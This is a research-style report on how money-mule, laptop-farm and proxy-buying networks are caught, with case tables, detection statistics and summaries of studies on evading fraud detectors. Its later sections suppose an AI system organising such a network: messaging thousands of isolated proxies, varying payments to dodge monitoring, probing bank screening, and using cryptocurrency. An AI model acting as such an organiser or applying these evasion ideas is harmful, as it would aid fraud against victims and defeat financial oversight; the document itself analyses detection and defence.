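The clearest success for pattern analysis came in Spain in July 2026, when police announced that they had dismantled a group accused of stealing and laundering about €140 million. The investigation began when officers identified 19 companies whose finances looked more like laundering than like business, according to Help Net Security's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million cybercrime network* (2026). Officers then used bank records, company registrations, surveillance and wiretaps to find over 800 bank accounts. SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026) reports 67 money mules.

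The statistical theory suggests that hubs are easier to find than the accounts around them, and this case fits that pattern. Police started with the 19 companies, which were suspicious in themselves, and worked outwards to people who may not have seemed suspicious on their own. But it is unclear what first drew attention to the companies. A bank's report or a victim's complaint could have come before the analysis.

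A Romanian group recruited hundreds of mules and sent them to the United Kingdom to open bank accounts, which then received victims' payments on fake invoices. The fraud dated back to 2018, and Romanian authorities began investigating in 2020 after noticing it (Eurojust (2025)). Investigators have identified 113 victims and estimate that the group made a profit of at least €3 million. A bank might notice hundreds of newcomers opening accounts for the same employer, but in this case the stolen money seems to have attracted attention first.

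In another Spanish case, a group brought 55 vulnerable Ukrainian women to Spain, accompanied them while they opened bank accounts, and sent them home shortly afterwards. The Brussels Times' *Spain arrests dozen suspects in scheme abusing Ukrainian refugee women* reports that the group made a profit of €4.75 million from automated online betting, much of it with stolen cards and identities. During a two-year investigation, police froze, blocked or identified 153 accounts in 11 countries. They also seized 500 SIM cards, which suggests that a few people were running many accounts themselves.

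### The first exposures compared

The table sorts the cases by what first brought each network to the authorities' attention, as far as anyone has made that public.

| Network | Proxies | Duration | Money or goods | First exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash withdrawals, Japan | over 100 | under 3 hours | 1.4–1.8 billion yen | Probably pattern: a flood of withdrawals on one bank's cards |
| Chapman's laptop farm | 1 main helper | 3 years | over $17 million | Unclear; a search of a shared location exposed the members |
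| Massachusetts laptop farms | at least 6 | over 3 years | over $5 million | Unclear; searches of shared locations followed |
| Cold medicine ring, Tennessee | at least 8 | 9 months | over 664 grams | Proxies stopped by police, by chance |
| Romanian mules in the UK | hundreds | at least 2 years before the inquiry | at least €3 million | The fraud, probably through victims' complaints |
| Spanish company network | 67 | unclear | about €140 million | Pattern: 19 companies with odd finances |
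| Accounts opened by Ukrainian women | 55 | unclear | €4.75 million | Unclear |

Seven networks are too few for meaningful percentages, especially when it is unknown how three of them were discovered. But none of the investigations clearly began with a search of a shared location. Police usually need grounds to enter a house, so something else has to come first. Searches matter because they can lead police from one suspect to many others.

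Informants don't appear in the table either, although the officers GAO interviewed named them among their main sources. Prosecutors have good reason to keep informants out of press releases, so some of the unclear cases may have started with an informant.

Employers are also missing from these accounts of how networks came to light. Hundreds of companies hired North Korean workers, and any of them could have noticed an employee who always kept the camera off or a laptop with remote-control equipment attached. Some may well have reported it. But an employer who finds one such worker can dismiss them without learning that the same house holds laptops from dozens of other companies.

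### Bursts and standing networks

The Japanese withdrawals left a signal strong enough to detect within minutes, but they were over before many banks would have reviewed an alert. An automatic block is about the only defence against such a fast burst. Alerts that wait for an analyst help the investigation but come too late to prevent the loss.

Before the burst, however, someone had to obtain the card data, make 1,600 cards, and recruit and instruct the people who would use them. That work probably took weeks, and any of the recruits could have gone to the police. But it left little in the banks' records, because nobody had to make an unusual payment until that morning.

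A long-running network gives a fainter signal, but the evidence accumulates. If a group of accounts is one standard deviation above normal in a typical month, and months vary independently, the pooled result is about 3.5 standard deviations above normal after one year and 6 after three years, which is how long Chapman's farm ran. This assumes that someone has picked out the right group and knows what is normal for it.

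Accidents also become more likely as a network grows and keeps running, and they can bring proxies to police attention without any statistical analysis or comparison group. Suppose each proxy has a one in a thousand chance per month of coming to police attention, whether through a traffic stop, a quarrel or a guilty conscience. Eight proxies over nine months would have a 7% chance of at least one such incident. A thousand proxies over a year would have about 12 incidents on average, and the chance of none would be around one in 160,000. The rate is invented, but at any similar rate a large network that runs for years will almost certainly have some members questioned.

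Whether that exposes the network depends on what those members know. In October 2026, Latvian police detained a courier born in 1959 who had been collecting cash from fraud victims and taking it to addresses that a member of the group gave him. He believed he worked for a foreign company, but he had never met his employer and took instructions by phone and messaging app, according to Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026). He could give police some addresses and a phone number, much less than investigators found in Chapman's house.

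The 12 incidents in the example could therefore fail to expose the network. They would happen in different towns, and each officer would meet someone who buys phones for a company and has the messages to prove it. To find the network, someone would have to notice that 12 people told the same story. This would still mean finding a pattern, but in police reports, which include far fewer innocent people than payment data.

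### The networks nobody found

Police found every network in the table, so the cases show how networks get caught, but not how often. They can also give a badly biased picture of how networks usually operate. Suppose 100 networks each keep their equipment in a single house and 1,000 others spread it out. If police find half of the first group and 1% of the second, then 50 of the 60 known networks use a single house, although 91% of all networks don't. A reader of the case reports would wrongly conclude that most organisers are careless.

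The durations are biased as well, because a network that has run undetected for ten years doesn't appear in any records. Chapman's farm lasted three years, which shows that a network can survive at least that long, but the known durations can't be used to estimate an average.

On the other hand, pattern analysis may have started more of these cases than public accounts show, because banks are not allowed to reveal that they filed a suspicious activity report and investigators rarely disclose their methods.

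Occasionally, hidden activity can be measured without catching the network behind it. In the cold medicine cases, the measure is the number of methamphetamine labs and dump sites that police found. Tennessee had tracked purchases electronically since 2006, yet it recorded 603 of these sites in 2007 and 2,326 in 2011. The state's comptroller later found that moving to NPLEx had not significantly reduced the illegal trade either (Drug Topics' *Pharmacy tracking has not slowed Tennessee meth production* (2014)). If the databases had been exposing most buying groups, producers would probably have struggled to keep getting their ingredient.

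Lab counts depend partly on how hard police look, and a new production method that needs only a plastic bottle and less pseudoephedrine spread at the same time. Still, the counts are the closest thing in these cases to a real failure rate, and they aren't encouraging. Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription instead, and lab incidents fell in both. That requirement makes each proxy's errand harder but doesn't detect proxies.

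Fortune puts the total income from North Korea's scheme at up to $600 million a year. Chapman's operation, one of the largest that US prosecutors have charged, brought in under $6 million a year, or about 1% of that. The estimate is rough and also covers companies outside the United States, but unless it is far too high, most of the money came through people prosecutors had not charged by then.

### If the organiser were an AI

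Several of these networks unravelled at points where people had to be physically present. The Spanish police used surveillance and wiretaps against the managers, then seized more than 170 smartphones. In the Massachusetts case, one helper travelled to China to meet the people behind the scheme. The group that used Ukrainian women sent someone to the bank with them. An AI organiser could not do such in-person work itself, so it would have to do without it or hire someone and trust them with a lot of knowledge about the network.

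Recruiters are a similar weak point. Police in the 2023 mule operation identified 474 of them, and a recruiter who talks can name a couple of dozen mules. Software could recruit people by message and keep them from knowing about each other. The Latvian courier's employer already worked this way, so an AI would be extending an existing practice.

An AI might also have less reason to put 90 laptops in one house. Human organisers concentrate equipment partly because finding, training and checking on 90 separate hosts is a lot of work. A program that can hold thousands of conversations at once could put one laptop in each of 90 homes, so that searching any one home would reveal at most one job. But it would have to pay 90 people, any of whom might talk.

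Much would stay the same. An employer would still need an address to send a laptop to, a bank would still require an identity document, and cameras at cash machines would still record faces, no matter who sent the instructions. Proxies would still get stopped for speeding, fall out with their spouses and receive unexpected tax bills. Those who weren't paid would complain, perhaps to the police.

Whether victims complain depends on what the network does and hardly at all on who runs it. Nearly every network in the table stole from someone, which gave the authorities a reason to investigate. The 1,000 proxies in the running example spend the organiser's money on phones and server rental. If that money came from fraud, the fraud victims could lead police to the organiser, as they probably did with the Romanian group. If an AI system had earned it by selling software, there would be no victims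 to complain. The cold medicine buyers are the nearest equivalent, because the pharmacy gets paid and each purchase looks legal. Even with a shared database of every sale, some officers found those cases through hotlines, informants and traffic stops.

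## What happens when the network adapts to the detector

Most of the detectors described so far were tested against criminals who did not adapt to them, as a real organiser could. Östman and colleagues, drawing on experts' assessments, list adaptive criminals and the deliberate imitation of ordinary customers among seven main difficulties in transaction monitoring. Much of what the earlier experiments found might not hold against either one. But every way of adapting has a drawback for the organiser, and most still leave at least one trace.

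### What the organiser gives up

The simplest change is to have each proxy do less, though the square root law makes this an expensive way to grow. If each proxy bought half as much for the same wage, the organiser would need 2,000 proxies and would pay twice the wages for the same goods. Twice as many people could expose the network by accident, and recruitment would leave a larger trace because someone would have to advertise for more people.

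An organiser can loosen the connections between proxies by using more payers, adding intermediaries, and not sending everyone the same instruction at once, but this reduces the organiser's control. If money passes through three people who each keep 5%, about 14% of it never arrives, and any of them could keep all of it. Spreading out instructions also slows the work, so the network can't act all at once as the cash-machine thieves did in Japan. Even after these changes, the proxies may still behave alike, and the intermediaries' accounts still show money passing straight through.

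Hired people already behave partly like ordinary customers because they pay rent and buy groceries. Their errands are harder to disguise. If a proxy may only buy what someone in their position would plausibly buy, the organiser has to match each job to a suitable person or give up some of the jobs. Matching jobs to people doesn't remove the proxies' links to a common payer or seller.

If the organiser spreads the network over more institutions, each one sees less of the activity. But the organiser must then deal with more identity checks and rules, including those of institutions they would rather avoid. The activity is still concentrated somewhere, such as at the payer's own bank or the marketplace that recruits the workers, and anyone who combines the institutions' data can still find it.

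Fixing one of these problems often makes another worse. Splitting the work into smaller jobs requires more recruits, and using more payers requires more companies, each with an owner's name on file at a bank.

### How far camouflage can hide a group

*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016), a study of fake reviews and followers, puts a mathematical limit on one kind of imitation, called camouflage, in which fraudsters also review or follow things that nobody paid them to promote. The researchers' program scores a group of users and products by dividing the number of links inside the group by the number of members. It starts with all users and products, removes the least suspicious one, recalculates the score, and repeats until none are left. It then returns the group that scored highest. In the version the researchers recommend, links to very popular products count for less.

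The reviews a fake reviewer adds as camouflage don't lower this score, because they are of products outside the group and aren't included in the sum. Facebook's SynchroTrap divided matching actions by an account's total activity, so camouflage could lower its score. This difference matters for human proxies because their ordinary activity provides plenty of camouflage.

In one test, the team planted 200 fake users and 200 fake products in a sample of Amazon reviews covering 2,000 users and 2,000 products. They tested four cases: no camouflage, two kinds of artificial camouflage, and hijacked accounts with real histories, which are the closest of the four to hired people. Once each fake user reviewed about eight of the 200 fake products, the program's F1 score was above 0.95 in all four cases. An older method reached 0.9 at most, and only without camouflage. But the average user in this sample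 had written about one review, so a user with eight was unusual.

The program always finds a group that scores at least half as high as the best possible one. Hooi and colleagues used this guarantee to calculate how many links a fraudulent group can contain before detection becomes certain. On TripAdvisor data, a group of 50 fake accounts and between 100 and 1,000 products could stay hidden only if it contained fewer than 2% of the possible reviews. That is less than one fake review per product, which would hardly be worth paying for. The limit was looser on the other three datasets, and it assumes that fraudsters write at least half of each promoted product's reviews.

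The program also found real fraud in a 2009 snapshot of Twitter with 41.7 million users. It flagged 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of all possible links between the two groups. The researchers checked a random sample by hand without knowing which accounts the program had flagged. They judged 57% of the followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts with similar follower counts. Many of the flagged accounts had openly advertised services that sell followers, yet Twitter had taken no action against them for seven years.

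A typical follower in that group followed about 2,900 of the same accounts, whereas the proxies in the running example might share only a payer and a few shops. In the simplest version of the score, 1,000 proxies with one payer have 1,000 links among 1,001 members, so they score about 1. Ten friends who all use the same ten shops have 100 links among 20 members and score 5. The program would rank the friends as more suspicious than the proxy network. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that the program is unlikely to detect a fraudulent group much less dense than the densest honest ones.

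Later work tries to address this weakness. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that FRAUDAR is susceptible to fraudsters who coordinate their accounts less closely. *HoloScope* (2017) adds information about sudden bursts of activity and bounds how much longer fraudsters would need to take to avoid detection. A detector can therefore be useful even against networks it fails to catch, if avoiding it forces them to act more slowly.

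### Hired workers who try to escape

The adversarial test closest to a proxy network involves hired people. *Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) used records of about a million paid tasks from two Chinese crowdturfing sites to identify 34,505 accounts that had done this work on Weibo, a microblogging service. Weibo had blocked only 16% of them.

The workers' profiles looked ordinary, and more than three-quarters of the accounts had been active for at least a year. But the workers received fewer comments than ordinary users, posted in bursts and at more regular intervals, and rarely used a phone. The team trained several detectors on 35 such traits. In a test with equal numbers of workers and ordinary active users, the best detector missed 3.4% of the workers and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the ordinary users. If only one user in a thousand were a worker, the same error rates would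 mean that just 1.5% of flagged accounts belonged to workers.

The team then simulated workers who changed some of their traits to match those of a typical user.

| What the workers know | Traits changed | Share who escape |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about the detector, with changes tailored to each worker | 1 | 20–50% |
| Everything about the detector, with changes tailored to each worker | 5 | 99% |
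| Everything about the detector, with the same changes for all | 15 | 99% |
| Only their own behaviour and that of ordinary users | 15 | up to 98%, depending on the detector |
| Nothing, so they choose traits at random | 15 | under 40% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that evasion is much less effective when workers know little about the detector. The table supports a more limited claim. Against the weakest detector, the main effect of knowing little was that workers needed about fifteen changes to escape instead of five. Some of those changes would also interfere with the job, since a worker paid to spread a message needs followers to spread it to.

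These workers were trying to evade a detector that was not retrained. In another simulation, a crowdturfing site made all its workers imitate ordinary users in the three easiest ways: the software they posted with, their bursts of activity and the regularity of their timing. Once the team retrained the detector on workers who had made these changes, the imitation achieved very little. The detector missed 4.2% of the workers, compared with 3.4% before, and its false-alarm rate fell slightly.

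New examples are harder for a bank to get than they were for the Weibo researchers, who copied their labels from job records that the crowdturfing sites left public to attract workers. One site had begun to restrict access by late 2013, but the researchers point out that anyone could still pose as a customer and see who took the job. An investigator looking into a proxy network could instead take one of the jobs and find out who pays. An organiser who hires thousands of strangers would struggle to keep investigators out.

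The study also tested poisoning, in which someone corrupts the examples that a detector learns from. When a site mixed ordinary accounts into its list of workers, the false-alarm rate rose by more than ten percentage points for some detectors, but by less than five for the most robust one. A proxy organiser can't edit a bank's records, but the bank may corrupt them by accident whenever an analyst closes an alert on a proxy, because that customer then appears innocent. In the Weibo tests, putting workers among the ordinary examples made all four detectors miss more workers.

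None of the real workers took part in the evasion tests. The simulations also treated every trait as independent and equally hard to change, which isn't true of people.

### Attacks on laundering detectors

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests in which simulated launderers attacked a graph neural network, a detector that uses the links between accounts. The tests used two of the AMLworld datasets. The launderers could redirect their own illicit payments among accounts already involved in laundering, but could not add accounts, change the amounts or alter anyone else's payments. They knew everything about the detector, and they knew every payment in the data, including which were illicit.

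Even with all this knowledge, the launderers reduced the detector's performance by at most a fifth, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision. When they redirected 5% or less of their payments, performance fell by less than 5%. In the earlier test, where a program altered AMLworld's schemes, one detector's average precision also fell by about a fifth.

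The defenders trained the detector on examples already altered by such an attack. It then lost no more performance than the original detector had lost to random redirection, even when the launderers redirected half of their payments. Performance without an attack changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the defenders trained against the same kind of attack that they later faced, and a real organiser might choose a different one.

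The damage also varied by pattern. In a separate test on artificial networks, where the attacker could redirect anyone's payments, average performance over 11 patterns fell from 99% to 80%, or to 88% with the defence. Detection of loops of five or six accounts fell below 60%, while detection of some patterns with many parallel routes fell much less. Detection of fan-out, the main trace in the running example, barely changed, but only because the attacker could change who received a payment and not who sent it. A proxy organiser would want to change the sender, so this test doesn't show how well fan-out detection would work against one.

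A group can also add accounts that make its existing ones look more honest. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated this for fake reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. Their attack was more effective than earlier ones on five real datasets. The attacker had no access to the detector but did have the full map of links between accounts. An organiser could not download that map from a bank, though much of it is public on a review site. The organiser of a proxy network would also have to pay another person for each extra account.

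Detectors built to resist one disguise may fail against another. *CAMERA* (2026) reports that methods ignoring links between dissimilar accounts did well on Reddit data but poorly on Instagram data. It proposes weighing several kinds of evidence and learning which are most informative in each case. This approach gave better results on most of the datasets tested.

Many criminals may not try to camouflage their activity. *Financial Fraud Detection using Jump-Attentive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) puts the share of financial fraud cases that involve camouflage at about 20%. The true share is probably higher, because fraudsters who disguise themselves well are less likely to be detected.

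### Secrecy against efficiency

Studies of criminal and terrorist networks describe the organiser's problem as a trade-off between secrecy and efficiency. Morselli, Giguère and Petit (2007), in *The Efficiency/Security Trade-off in Criminal Networks*, compared a drug-importing network with the September 11 hijackers. The importers had to act often, so they kept communication short and ran it through a busy core, which exposed the people in it. The hijackers were working towards a single event far in the future, so they could keep their distance from each other. Krebs (2002), in *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells*, calculated that the 19 hijackers were 4.75 steps apart on average through their trusted contacts. A few meetings cut this to 2.79 when they needed to coordinate.

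A network that buys goods every month is more like the drug importers. A human organiser can't keep up with 1,000 people alone. At the ratio of mules to recruiters in the 2023 European police operation, the organiser would need more than 40 handlers. Software could write to all 1,000 proxies directly, so each would be one step from the organiser and wouldn't know any of the others. This would make the network more efficient and more secret than one with handlers.

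This removes only part of the trade-off. Suppose each handler manages 50 proxies for $3,000 a month. A network of 1,000 proxies then needs 20 handlers, who cost $60,000 a month on top of the proxies' $100,000 in wages. If software replaced the handlers at almost no cost, the organiser could spend the savings on 600 more proxies and give each one about 38% less to do. By the square root law, the group's statistical signal would then fall by only about a fifth. The organiser would still have to pay the proxies' wages and accept the delays that come with smaller, more scattered jobs.

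Direct contact also puts the organiser back at the centre of a star-shaped network. Even if the proxies know nothing about each other, the messaging service or marketplace that carries the instructions could see one source writing to all of them. To hide that, the organiser would need many accounts, which software can run easily but the organiser would still have to obtain.

### The case that AI favours the organiser

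The fullest argument that AI shifts the balance comes from research on sanctions. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examines how states such as North Korea and Iran pay for weapons programmes. Arnold, who once served on the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, relied mainly on interviews, official reports and earlier research.

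People who run networks of shell companies have limited time and make mistakes in names, addresses and registrations. UN investigators once connected errors in one ship's registration to evasion networks they had not known about. Software could fill in thousands of forms consistently, invent a different background for each company, and keep some companies dormant until needed. An organiser of proxies could use the same methods to run many payers that seem unrelated.

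Arnold expects AI programs to vary the size, timing and route of payments in response to detection, and to test screening systems for weaknesses. Software could change its behavior every day, whereas a human-run network usually changes its habits after an arrest or a seizure.

The third advantage is that police would have no key person to arrest. Investigators have spent decades learning to find the few people a network depends on, because replacing them can take months. If software moves the money and sends the instructions, its owner can copy it, and it might keep running after the owner's arrest. This argument is strong for the organiser's side but weaker for the proxies, who still have to be replaced one at a time.

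Cryptocurrency could make the organiser even harder to stop. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that an AI agent can hold and send cryptocurrency without a bank, so nobody can easily freeze the account or reverse a payment. But on most blockchains, the shared records of these payments, anyone can see the amounts and addresses. They could see the fan-out from a wallet that paid 1,000 others, unless the organiser used a service that mixes funds. Most proxies would also want to exchange their wages for ordinary money, and exchanges often have to identify customers and monitor transactions, though Marino and Juels note that some enforce these rules poorly.

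Much of this is still a forecast. The uses of AI documented in Arnold's paper are mostly forgery and impersonation. After governments warned employers about North Korean remote workers, the workers began using AI to write applications and disguise their faces in live video interviews. In early 2024, criminals used a fake video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them nearly $27 million. These cases show that criminals adopt AI quickly and that at least one state changed its methods in response to warnings.

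There is much less evidence of AI systems running whole networks. Arnold writes in the summary that states are beginning to use AI to probe screening systems, but the detailed discussion describes only what such a system could do and gives no actual case. The agent-run networks are also hypothetical. In June 2025, FATF considered the evidence on AI in this area "too nascent to draw conclusions", as quoted by Arnold. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so the lack of cases from 2025 is weak evidence about what they could do now.

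### What could still go wrong for an AI organiser

An AI organiser might be detectable from its writing. A person who runs 20 proxies writes to each a little differently, while one model writing to thousands may repeat the same phrases. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that language models repeat themselves when answering open-ended questions, and that different models often give similar answers. On RentAHuman, reused templates had already linked postings from accounts that kept changing their names. An organiser could ask the model for more variety, but would then have to check that the proxies still understand the instructions in the same way. Banks rarely see these messages, so repeated phrasing is mainly useful to marketplaces and messaging services.

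The organiser would also have trouble controlling the people it hires. They forget jobs, buy the wrong phone, ask a friend to help, or post about their employer online. Some of this unpredictability would help the organiser, because it makes the proxies look less coordinated. But it also makes precise imitation hard, since the organiser can only ask people to behave in a certain way. If the organiser gives more work to the reliable people, they become easier to spot. On Weibo, the 9% of workers who had done more than 100 tasks completed 90% of the work, and the best detector missed only 1.1% of them.

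Constant adjustment also requires feedback, and banks give very little. A customer can tell when a bank declines a payment or closes an account, but the bank must keep any SAR secret and may let the payment through. An organiser who tests the system with small payments therefore can't tell whether a payment went unnoticed or the bank reported it to FinCEN.

An organiser also learns little from account closures. Suppose an organiser tries two styles of behaviour on 500 proxies each, and banks close 8 accounts in one group and 12 in the other. If the styles were equally risky, a split at least that uneven would happen about half the time. The organiser would need many more closures to learn which style was safer, and would lose a proxy and risk an investigation with each one.

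Wang and colleagues similarly thought that crowdturfing workers could not work out a detector by trial and error, because they would have to create millions of accounts and wait for bans. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025) looked for signs that customers of a large Danish bank were keeping payments just below its secret alert thresholds. They found none, which suggests that launderers there had not discovered the thresholds, at least not in large enough numbers to show up in the data. An AI could run more experiments than those customers, but it would not be told what triggered an alert either.

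Banks can use AI as well. In a Bank of England survey that Arnold cites, 75% of UK financial firms said they used it. AI might help most against proxy networks by making close attention cheap, which is also the organiser's main advantage. The million false alarms in the earlier example would occupy about 280 analysts for a year, but if software could review each alert for a dollar, reviewing all of them would cost a million dollars. The software could also check every time who else the customer's payer was paying, which a busy analyst may skip.

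Arnold is less optimistic about defenders. Criminals can train their systems on leaked records and anything else they find, while privacy law limits each bank to its own share of the data. Banks also hesitate to use models whose decisions they can't explain to a regulator. These are real handicaps, but leaked records don't show how a particular bank's detector works, and an organiser sees even less of the ordinary population than a bank does.

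Project Hertha's 26% improvement in detecting new kinds of crime came from adding a view of activity across banks, which better software at a single bank would not provide. The same paper, however, presents the improvement as a gain over older rules to show what AI can do for defenders.
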